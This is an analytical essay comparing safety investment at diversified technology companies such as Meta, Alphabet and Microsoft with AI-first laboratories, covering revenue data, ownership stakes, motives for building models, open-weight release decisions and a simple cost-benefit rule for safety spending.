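# Safety investment at technology companies whose main business is not AI

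## The companies compared and what counts as safety investment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Some companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, sell little else. Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Alibaba also build or buy them, but earn most of their money from advertising, software, cloud services, retail, devices or chips. People disagree about whether companies with another main business will spend less on keeping their models from doing harm. The dispute is hard to settle without first agreeing on which companies belong in each group and what counts as safety spending.

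A diversified company develops frontier AI but earns most of its revenue from something else. An AI-first laboratory is a company whose main product is AI models or services built on them. Business analysts draw much the same distinction. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) considers whether AI helps or threatens the core business of each of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and treats OpenAI and its rivals separately as "model makers". Economists call a product a complement if using it with another product makes that other product more valuable. An AI model can be a complement to a diversified company's phones or advertising system, whereas an AI-first laboratory sells the model itself.

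For some companies, annual accounts clearly show the main business. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of the $201.0 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for 2025, and $294.7 billion of the $402.8 billion in Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). Microsoft has no dominant line of business. GeekWire's *Which Microsoft businesses are growing and shrinking* (2026), which draws on the company's filing, reports that server products and cloud services brought in $129.4 billion of Microsoft's $331.8 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026. Business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 were second, at $102 billion.

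| Company | Largest source of revenue, with share of total | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising, 97.6% (2025) | Diversified |
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | Advertising, 73.2% (2025) | Diversified |
| Microsoft | Server products and cloud services, 39.0% (year to June 2026) | Diversified |
| Amazon | Retail | Diversified |
| Apple | Devices | Diversified |
| Nvidia | Chips | Diversified |
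| Alibaba | Online retail | Diversified |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Rocket launches and satellite internet | Diversified since February 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Z.ai | AI models and services | AI-first |
| DeepSeek | AI models, with a hedge fund behind it | AI-first |

The revenue test works less well for Microsoft than for Meta because the revenue table does not separate Microsoft's AI revenue from the rest. Microsoft's largest line includes Azure, the cloud service on which customers rent computing power for AI, and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The second largest includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. GeekWire identifies these two lines as the ones where Microsoft makes the most money from AI. The claim that Microsoft earns most of its revenue from something other than AI is therefore a judgement, though a fairly safe one. Meta would need reclassifying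 if its sales of AI to other businesses ever rivalled its advertising. When it announced its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that AI was speeding up the core business and opening "entirely new enterprise opportunities".

The other half of the definition, developing frontier AI, is also a matter of degree. In mid-2025 Stratechery listed no model for Apple or Microsoft and rated Amazon's as poor. Anthropic now names both Amazon and Microsoft as competitors, which suggests they have since moved closer to the frontier. Apple remains a marginal member of the group, and Nvidia matters more as a chip supplier than as a developer. Meta and Alphabet are the clearest cases, so evidence about them should carry the most weight.

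### Hard cases

Google DeepMind is a research laboratory inside an advertising company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. The combined laboratory builds the Gemini models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports three business segments (Google Services, Google Cloud and a collection of smaller ventures) and lists some costs separately as "Alphabet-level activities". These activities lost $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion the year before, and Alphabet attributes the loss mainly to shared AI research and development. Alphabet therefore reports a large part of its AI research separately from its advertising business, although advertising is the largest source of the cash that pays for it. The $16.8 billion is not Google DeepMind's budget, and it does not separate safety work from the training of new models.

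Google DeepMind belongs with the diversified companies by revenue, but its staff and research look more like those of Anthropic or OpenAI. This makes it the main test of any general claim. If the source of a company's income determines its investment in safety, Google DeepMind's investment should resemble Meta's. If it resembles Anthropic's instead, something other than income must explain it.

A related difficulty is whether to examine a parent company or its AI division. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade nine AI developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud rather than their parents, Alphabet and Alibaba, and it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. A division's grade may be higher or lower than its parent deserves, because the parent controls the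 budget and often the products that use the model.

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, was AI-first until February 2026, when SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought it. By June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) was ranking "xAI owner SpaceX" alongside OpenAI and Anthropic in the AI race. What xAI did before the purchase is evidence about AI-first laboratories, and what it has done since is evidence about diversified companies. That sounds like a natural experiment, but a poor one. Musk led both companies before the sale and after it, few months have passed, and some decisions that became visible after February must have been in train earlier.

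DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is AI-first by definition because its product is AI models. But its early money came from trading in financial markets, and a laboratory funded this way has less need to earn from its models than one that depends on customers and outside investors. DeepSeek should therefore count as AI-first in arguments about what a company sells, though it may fit better with companies whose main business is not AI in arguments about where a company's funding comes from.

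### Ownership across the two groups

The diversified companies also own parts of the laboratories. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, more than Alphabet's entire 2025 net income of $132.2 billion. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into more shares under certain limits. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent.

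A group of chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its IPO. Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion of that, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Microsoft's larger interest is in OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI put Microsoft's holding at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, after a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI raised more money in February 2026, and in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said the new funding did not change the terms between them. According to a commentary on Bubbles that relays Microsoft's accounts to the end of March 2026, the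 stake was still about 27 percent, and Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. The investment is a small but significant source of Microsoft's profits. For the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) attributed about $5.0 billion of its $133.7 billion net income to OpenAI.

Holding shares in Anthropic does not make Amazon or Alphabet an AI-first laboratory. The shares carry no votes, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. The companies record any rise in the shares' value as an investment gain, separate from revenue. But the holdings mean that the two groups are not independent samples. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of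 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. Lichtenberg describes the result as a combination of competition and cooperation.

It makes sense to credit safety research to the company that decides on it and carries it out. Part of the money Amazon put into Anthropic presumably paid for safety research, but this is hard to count as Amazon's safety investment, because Amazon bought an asset for its expected return and had no say over the research budget.

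### Which harms count

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a company devotes to preventing harm from AI systems, along with the revenue it forgoes or delays for that purpose. Most of the debate about frontier models concerns two kinds of harm. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run essential services. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and it is mainly meant to prevent loss of control.

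Large technology companies did a great deal of work that they called safety long before they had frontier models. They removed illegal posts, screened advertisements, protected personal data and defended accounts against thieves. This work is often valuable, and AI now does some of it, but its purpose is not to prevent harm from AI systems. The Future of Life Institute makes a comparable distinction in its index, which lists user privacy and watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-made content) under "Current Harms", technical safety research and the monitoring of a company's own AI systems under "Existential Safety", and tests for dangerous capabilities under "Risk Assessment".

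Some work falls on both sides of any such boundary. Protecting customers' passwords is ordinary security, but protecting the trained parameters of a frontier model from theft may prevent catastrophic misuse. The index also lists protecting a model's safeguards against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove them, under "Current Harms", though a model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon as easily as commit fraud. This protection matters most for models with open weights, whose developers release the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. The index also records lawsuits alleging that chatbots made by OpenAI and Google encouraged users to harm themselves. Preventing this is safety investment because the harm comes from the AI system, but it belongs in a separate count because it is neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control.

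How much a company with a social network invests in safety depends heavily on the definition. Meta lists "our ongoing privacy, safety, security, and content and advertising review and enforcement efforts" together among the factors that could affect its business, and its income statement gives no separate amount for any of them, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a company of this type spends $4 billion a year on reviewing posts and advertisements, $1 billion on privacy and account security, and $50 million on alignment and on testing its models for dangerous capabilities. It invests $5.05 billion in safety if all of this counts, but only $50 million if the definition is limited to alignment and dangerous-capability tests. Suppose also that an AI laboratory spends $100 million on privacy and ordinary security and $150 million on alignment and dangerous-capability tests. The company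 outspends the laboratory about twenty to one by the broad definition, while the laboratory outspends the company three to one by the narrow one.

### The five parts of safety investment

Staff are the most intuitive part of safety investment, but they are hard to count. Alphabet had 190,820 employees at the end of 2025 and Meta had 78,865, but these totals don't show how many people work on safety. One company may have a dedicated safety team, while another spreads the same work among engineers who also build the product. Counting job titles would make the first company look more serious about safety, perhaps wrongly.

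Spending figures have a similar problem because published accounts combine safety with other research. Meta spent $57.4 billion on research and development in 2025. Alphabet spent $61.1 billion, which includes pay at Waymo, its self-driving car company. The share spent on safety also depends on what it is divided by. If Alphabet spent $168 million a year on alignment and dangerous-capability tests (another invented figure), that would be 1 percent of the loss on its Alphabet-level activities, about 0.3 percent of its research and development, and 0.04 percent of its revenue. A very large company can easily spend more dollars on safety than a laboratory does, but a much smaller share. The dollar amount helps show how much work gets done, while the share helps show how much the company cares about safety relative to everything else.

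Computing power should have its own entry because safety researchers need the same chips that a company could use to train its next model or serve customers. They use them to run experiments on models, test the models before release and monitor them afterwards. In 2025, capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was $91.4 billion at Alphabet and $72.2 billion at Meta. These totals give a rough idea of how much capacity each company is adding, but they don't show which teams use it.

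Outsiders can count and read published research, but it comes from the staff, money and computing power already described, so adding it to them would count the same effort twice. The amount published also depends on a company's publishing habits. Research that stays inside the company can still make its models safer, and a published paper may have no effect on what the company sells. A developer's safety framework is a published set of rules on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Writing a framework costs little, but delaying a release to follow it can be expensive.

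Revenue that a company gives up by delaying or restricting a product never appears in its accounts, because the sales did not happen. It counts as safety investment only if safety was the reason. Meta delayed unveiling a flagship model in 2025, but a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Stratechery said the company was struggling to develop cutting-edge technology, which makes the delay a quality problem. A loss imposed by a government doesn't count either, such as when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. Anthropic's earlier refusal to let the Pentagon use its model without restriction is a better example, because the company lost the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute.

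Even then, the size of the sacrifice is a guess. If a model that would have earned $10 million a day comes out a month late, the delay costs its developer at most $300 million in sales, and less if customers wait. When a diversified company holds back a free assistant inside a social network, there is no price from which to calculate lost sales, and any loss is spread across advertising revenue that changes for many other reasons.

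## Why a company builds frontier models that it does not mainly sell

Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). Its capital expenditure that quarter was $34.91 billion. Income from selling AI models cannot justify spending on that scale, so Meta must have other reasons. Five motives explain most of what diversified companies do in AI, and most of these companies have more than one.

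### Improving the core product

Meta has the most direct motive. Its ranking systems determine which posts and advertisements each person sees on Facebook and Instagram. If they better predict what someone will watch or buy, people stay longer and each advertisement sells more, so advertisers will pay more for it. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Meta (2025) told investors that AI recommendation systems were already making posts more relevant, and that the core business could still profitably use far more computing power than it was getting.

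Meta also uses AI to make advertisements. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that Meta can generate many versions of an advertisement at very little extra cost and keep the ones that perform best. It can also label the items for sale in its users' photos and videos. Meta's Advantage+ tools automate an advertiser's choice of audience, placement and budget. In the second quarter of 2026 they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising. This is the largest figure Meta has disclosed for any of its AI systems, but it overstates what AI adds, since many of these advertisers would presumably buy from Meta without the tools.

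Much of this doesn't need a frontier model. A ranking system is a specialised predictor trained on data such as clicks and viewing times, and Meta ran such systems long before it released a chatbot. Advertising therefore explains Meta's heavy spending on AI better than it explains the training of general-purpose models. Zuckerberg gave a different reason for training those models in an October 2026 interview with the Financial Times, which appears in The Irish Times as *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI 'frontier'*. He said Meta had to be at the frontier to give individuals a capable personal assistant. The advertising business is funding this new product for now.

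### Avoiding dependence on a rival

Microsoft built its AI products on OpenAI's models while OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to many of the same customers. In its 2025 review, Stratechery listed access to leading models as the main resource Microsoft could run short of. By then the two companies were on poor terms, and OpenAI was threatening to complain to the antitrust authorities. Stratechery still thought Microsoft had most of the leverage, but only until their contract would expire in 2030.

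Before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a clause in its contract with Microsoft allowed OpenAI's board to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. The AI Now Institute cites reports that OpenAI officials had proposed using the clause. Microsoft had meanwhile opened a competing division, Microsoft AI, under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

A model built to avoid dependence on a supplier can be useful without being the best. A supplier that knows its customer has a tolerable alternative can't raise its price very far, so the in-house model may be worth its cost even if few people use it. But signing up several suppliers costs less and gives a company much of the same protection. Stratechery recommended that Microsoft do this by investing more in other developers, such as xAI and Mistral. Fear of dependence is a strong reason to build a model only when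 there are few good suppliers, or when all of them want the same customers.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want another company's AI to restrict Meta in the same way.

### Defending against a new interface

Alphabet has the most to lose if people change how they look for information. Google can auction several ad spaces on a page of search results, but a chatbot gives one answer, which leaves less room for ads. Stratechery therefore classed chatbots as disruptive to Google's core business. They might serve users better than search and still earn less money.

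Google responded by putting AI-written summaries into its search results. Stratechery judged in mid-2025 that the summaries had improved search without, so far, reducing Google's revenue from it. The summaries also immediately gave Google's Gemini models a huge audience. The AI Now Institute calls these users captive, noting that a US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

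A company in Alphabet's position might spend heavily on models without expecting to sell many, because protecting its existing business can justify the investment even if the models never make a profit. For illustration, if a rival's chatbot took 6 percent of Alphabet's 2025 advertising revenue, Alphabet would lose about $17.7 billion a year. That is slightly more than its total 2025 loss on Alphabet-level activities, where it records its shared AI research, although lost revenue is not the same as lost profit.

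Meta faces a weaker version of the same threat, because time spent with a chatbot leaves people less time to look at a feed with advertisements. Stratechery inferred from Zuckerberg's hurried recruiting in 2025 that the danger to Meta's core business was greater than the newsletter had previously thought, but embarrassment over a poor model would also explain the hurry.

Amazon offers clearer evidence that companies take the threat seriously. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can run errands such as ordering groceries, and Amazon soon blocked it from shopping on its site, as The Irish Times notes. A shopper who sends an agent doesn't browse Amazon's pages or see its advertisements. The block also supports the case against dependence, since it shows how easily a platform's owner can limit a rival's product.

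### Raising demand for cloud services and chips

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent cloud computing power to other companies. AI developers need it to train their models, and they need more each time someone uses one. The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud companies are in the best position to profit from AI because they gain whichever model succeeds. They control the supply of computing power while it is scarce. If models become more efficient, the cloud companies' costs fall and cheaper AI attracts more users.

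The second half of that argument relies on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited it in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals. The effect is possible but not guaranteed. If each query needs a tenth of the computing power, the number of queries must grow more than tenfold for cloud companies to rent out more machines.

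Investors seemed doubtful at first. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent on the day of the DeepSeek panic, while Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. This is roughly what one would expect if cheap models help companies that use AI in other products and hurt the company that sells the chips. But one day of trading is weak evidence, and investors were reacting to a claim about costs that few people had checked.

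A company can sell computing power without training a frontier model. Microsoft's cloud grew by offering OpenAI's models, and Amazon's offers Anthropic's. Cloud companies can even make money from a model that its developer gives away. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta's latest open model is available to developers through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The wish to sell computing power explains why cloud companies want AI to spread and why they invest in laboratories that will be large customers. It explains why Amazon also trains its own models only when combined with Amazon's wish not to depend on Anthropic.

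Nvidia wants as many companies as possible to train and run models on its chips, and it publishes open models, called Nemotron, that make this easier. It has also invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. An AI boom would help Nvidia less if Google won most of the business, because Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself.

### Making a complement cheap by giving it away

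Giving away an expensive model can make sense if it helps the company sell something else. Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, explained the logic for ordinary software in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Two products are complements if demand for one rises when the price of the other falls. When flights to Miami get cheaper, for example, more people want hotel rooms there, and hotels can charge more. A company therefore wants its product's complements to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky advised companies to try to push their complements towards the commodity price, which is the lowest price they can sustain. It arises when many competitors sell goods that buyers can't tell apart. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the same strategy, says he probably got the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

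Spolsky's best example is the personal computer. Microsoft gave IBM a non-exclusive licence to its operating system so that it could sell the same system to every company that copied IBM's machine. Competition among these companies drove down the price of computers, and each additional computer sold needed an operating system. Spolsky argues that companies fund open-source software for the same reason. In his account, IBM was becoming a consulting business, and consultants do well when the software they install is cheap.

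The strategy can fail in two ways. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the server business did poorly and Netscape's new owner dropped it. Sun Microsystems sold computers but promoted both free software and Java, a language that let programs run on anybody's computer. Sun was making its own computers a commodity along with the software, and Spolsky asks where it expected to make money. He also warns that free software still costs a lot to write. His evidence supports his rule only loosely, since he admits that Netscape's managers may have had no plan and may simply have gone along with their programmers.

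The argument only partly fits Meta. AI tools for making advertisements are a true complement to the feed space Meta sells, because an advertiser needs both the space and something to put in it. Cheap tools should therefore increase demand for the space. But Meta could offer advertisers these tools for free and keep the model behind them secret. In much of Meta's other work, such as answering users' questions, the model is an input to a service, and the customer never chooses or buys it separately.

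Spolsky's account of browsers offers a better reason to publish the weights. Microsoft was already giving its browser away, so Netscape couldn't undercut it on price. Spolsky thinks Netscape released its code to stop Microsoft from gaining a monopoly that Microsoft could later exploit. A company that fears monopoly prices for AI, or having to accept another company's terms, has a similar reason to keep a free model available.

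### The arithmetic of building, buying and releasing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI features add 20 to a platform's yearly profit before the cost of the model. An outside supplier would charge 10 for a model, and building one of the same quality would cost 6. The platform keeps 14 if it builds and 10 if it buys. It earns the 20 from the features either way, so it should build if building costs less than the supplier's fees.

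The answer changes easily:

| Situation | Added by AI features | Cost of the model | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a supplier | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Build an equally good model | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Build a weaker model | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Buy after competition cuts the supplier's fees | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Buy, on a platform half the size | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Build, on a platform half the size | 10 | 6 | 4 |

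Larger companies have more reason to build their own models, because a supplier's fees grow with use while the cost of training a model stays much the same. (The cost of running it also grows with use, but the table leaves this out.) A failed model can wipe out the advantage. The case for building also weakens as models become commodities, so a company that made AI very cheap for everyone would have less reason to build its own. But the price may be low only while somebody keeps supplying a free or cheap alternative.

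Once the platform has built its model, publishing the weights raises its profit only if outside improvements are worth more to it than the profit it loses by helping rivals. Outsiders may improve the model or write software that makes it cheaper to run, and the platform can use their work. Suppose these improvements are worth 3 to the platform and rivals' use of the model costs it 1. Publishing the weights then raises its profit from 14 to 16. If rivals' use cost it 5 instead, its profit would fall to 12.

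A laboratory that lives on model sales has one more loss to count. Say it earns 20 from customers and spends 6 on building the model, which also leaves 14. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut its price. If it loses half its sales, the outside improvements must be worth 10 more than they would need to be for the platform. In general:

*release pays if R > H + S*

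where R is the value of outside improvements, H is the cost of helping rivals, and S is the profit lost on model sales. For a platform that doesn't sell access to its model, S is zero.

### Meta's changes between open and closed models

Zuckerberg made much the same argument in his 2024 letter, without the algebra. He argued that a model would improve faster with many outside developers working on it, and that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing designs for its servers and data centres. These benefits correspond to R. He expected AI to remain so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage, so H would be small. He also noted that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that releasing Llama, Meta's family of open models, "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability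 to invest in research". He also argued that openness makes AI safer.

Meta's releases since then have been less consistent.

| Date | Model | Weights | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama, in several versions | Open | Outside developers, by downloading it |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Users of Meta's own apps, and selected partners |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Anyone with a suitable laptop |
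| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Businesses and subscribers |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Anyone with enough hardware, or through hosting companies |

According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. Meta may still have earned a small share of its revenue from AI products. The AI Now Institute cites a 2024 forecast by Meta that its generative AI products would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, which would have been at most 1.5 percent of the company's revenue that year.

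Muse Spark is harder to explain because Meta kept the weights to itself even though it had almost no sales to protect, and S was therefore still close to zero. The model was the first from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit Meta created after Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as mainly an in-house tool and even more proprietary than the models that Meta's rivals sell.

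One possibility is that H had gone up. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new unit. It had also recruited researchers on pay packages reportedly worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta said the resulting model could match Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the computing power, which a competitor would have found well worth copying. But Meta may also have been planning to sell later models, or have been cautious for safety reasons. Kahn reports that it hoped to publish future versions, which suggests that it had not yet settled on a policy.

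In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made them by distillation, training them on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. Meta could therefore gain some of the benefits of openness without giving away its best work. It also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

Zuckerberg published a long essay with the release. PPC Land counted 16 uses of "open source" in it and none of "advertising". Part of the essay fits poorly with his 2024 letter. He now wrote that innovations are copied within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If so, H is large for a company's newest model and small for one a few months old.

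Meta did something close to this in October. It launched Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, and kept it closed. The Irish Times reports that the best versions go directly to businesses and that prices run from 20 cents per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's use) to $200 a month. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* adds that subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Three days later, Meta published the weights of the older model, as it had promised in August (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

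Under the formula, a company should sell its newest model and give away the previous one when S is large for the newest and small for the previous one. The older model could even help sales if developers start with the free version and later pay for the better one. Another explanation is that Meta opens its models when it is behind and closes them when it thinks it has caught up. Nolan suggests that the return to openness in August was partly an attempt to regain momentum, and that it gave Meta a political argument for support from users and government. This explanation also fits Llama and Muse Wonder, but not the original Muse Spark, which trailed its rivals and stayed closed.

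R is the term in the formula with the least evidence behind it. Mint lists several widely used programs that can run Muse Spark Open and seven companies that host it, which shows that outsiders adopt Meta's work but not that they give useful improvements back. One of the improvements at launch came from Meta itself, which wrote code to speed up one of these programs on Nvidia and AMD chips. Meta claimed that individual routines ran up to 3.95 times as fast, but that the whole system gained only 3 percent on one AMD chip. It has not said how much the work of outside developers has saved it since Llama, so nobody can check whether openness has paid off.

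### Whether a model for sale is still an input

Judged by revenue, Meta still uses AI mainly to support its other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $1.10 billion, or 1.7 percent of its revenue, outside advertising and its virtual-reality and glasses division. That amount was 59 percent higher than a year earlier, but it covers several businesses besides AI, and Muse Wonder went on sale only after the quarter ended. Meta would need almost 11 million subscribers paying $200 a month to bring in a tenth of its current revenue.

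However, revenue share can mislead as a guide to what a company will publish, because the company decides on each release separately. Meta can earn most of its revenue from advertising and still keep a model closed in order to sell it. In the formula, Meta must compare S, the expected profit from selling the model, with the net benefit of openness, not with its advertising income. If outside improvements to the model are worth 3 and the help to rivals costs 1, any S above 2 is enough to keep the model closed, whether Meta earns 20 or 2,000 from advertising.

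The difference between the two roles may be clearer when the company has too few chips, because a business that sold models would serve its paying customers first, while one that used them as an input would give priority to its own products. Meta told investors in 2025 that if superintelligence took longer than it hoped, the extra computing power would go to the core business. Since then it has taken on subscribers, who will complain if the service slows down. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduces, its finance chief, Susan Li, warned in October 2026 that Muse needs so much computing power that adding users will require "significant investment". She also expected Meta to use that power more than ten times as efficiently within a year.

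Alphabet has been in this mixed position for longer, using Gemini to protect search while also selling access to the model through Google Cloud. Stratechery argued that the cloud business was the more promising of the two because Google had no existing income to protect there. Google, which keeps its most advanced models closed, could never make Zuckerberg's argument that open models cost Meta no sales.

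### Apple and the choice to buy

Apple could afford to build a frontier model, but so far it has mostly chosen to use other companies' models. It has small models that run on its devices and some computing capacity, but in 2025 Stratechery placed it nowhere near the cutting edge. Apple had already added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the iPhone's software. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini.

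The motives that drive the other companies are weaker at Apple. People use chatbots on phones and laptops, so better chatbots make Apple's devices more useful no matter who develops them. Apple sells little cloud computing and has no search engine to defend. It also has a strong bargaining position, since AI developers want to reach iPhone owners and several of them can supply a good model. Apple is like the company in the example above whose supplier charges 3.

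Buying a model has drawbacks that don't appear in the first year. Stratechery pointed out that OpenAI had taken on Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, and his team to develop devices, so Apple's supplier may become its competitor. Stratechery thought Apple would have to make a large acquisition, preferably Mistral, and commit billions of dollars more if it wanted independence. For now, a company that buys its model also gets whatever alignment work the supplier did and has limited means to change it.

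Apple shows that having another main business does not by itself lead a company to build frontier models. The decision depends more on whether AI threatens that business and whether the company can get a good model elsewhere on acceptable terms.

China's large technology companies have made a similar range of choices. Alibaba sells cloud computing and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, which gives developers a reason to rent its servers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao, most resembles Meta because it has feeds to improve and a new interface to worry about. Tencent develops its own Hunyuan models, but in early 2025 it also added DeepSeek's free model to its apps. Xiaomi makes phones and electric cars but also trains its own MiMo models and publishes weights, so a device maker can evidently build models too.

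### What building costs

Capital expenditure is the best public measure of how much these companies are willing to pay for frontier models, although it covers far more than that, because the same data centres also rank posts, store photographs and serve cloud customers. Meta (2026) expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, Meta had planned in January 2025 to spend at most $65 billion that year.

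| Company and period | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $91.4 billion | 23% |
| Meta, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 36% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | 54% |

Alphabet spent more than Meta in 2025, but it had twice the revenue and a large cloud business to help pay for its data centres. Meta has been building on a similar scale with almost no outside customers for its computing power. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.12 billion in the third. Freedom Bunker notes that Amazon's had already turned negative. Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, but it can't keep doubling its spending each year out of advertising alone.

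Meta has begun to look for buyers for its spare computing power. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that it was building a cloud business to sell this capacity (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Zuckerberg confirmed days later that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg: an AI cloud business for Meta 'makes sense'*). In November, Meta chose Dave Brown, who had spent nearly two decades at Amazon's cloud division, as its next head of infrastructure (News India Times, 2026, *Meta's Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027*).

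A cloud business would give Meta the same interest in other companies' AI that Amazon and Microsoft have. It would also make spare computing power more expensive to use inside the company. When Meta can't rent out a spare chip, using it costs little more than the electricity. Once a customer is willing to pay for the chip, a team that wants it for research, including safety research, has to justify the lost rent.

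## The case that diversified companies will invest less in safety

A safety team that has to justify its chips against lost rent must show what its work is worth to the company. One side of the debate expects this to be hard in a company that makes its money from something else. Its argument has five premises:

1. A diversified company values its model for what the model adds to the core business.
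2. Safety research adds little to that business.
3. Business customers pay for reliability more readily than users of free, advertising-funded services do.
4. A company that enters late puts speed first.
5. The researchers who care most about safety choose employers founded for that purpose.

If all five premises hold, a diversified company will invest less in safety than an AI-first laboratory with a comparable model. Different people have defended different premises, some of them while making another point. The conclusion can be right even if some of the premises are false. A company might spend less on safety just because its customers won't pay for it, or just because it is in a hurry and loses more by testing for another month.

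### The spending rule

A company that cares only about profit should keep spending on safety until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. What comes back is the fall in the losses that the company itself expects to bear, plus any profit from extra sales. For a single project:

*the project pays if F × L + G > C*

where F is the fall in the chance of a serious accident, L is the damage the company would bear if one happened, G is the profit from extra sales, and C is the cost of the project.

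Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $100 million cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that the company would bear $5 billion of the damage. The expected saving is 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is only half of what the company spends. The spending would then pay for itself only if it also brought in at least $50 million in profit from extra sales.

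| | Seller to businesses | Advertising company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses avoided | $50 million | $50 million |
| Profit from extra sales | $60 million | $10 million |
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result | Gain of $10 million | Loss of $40 million |

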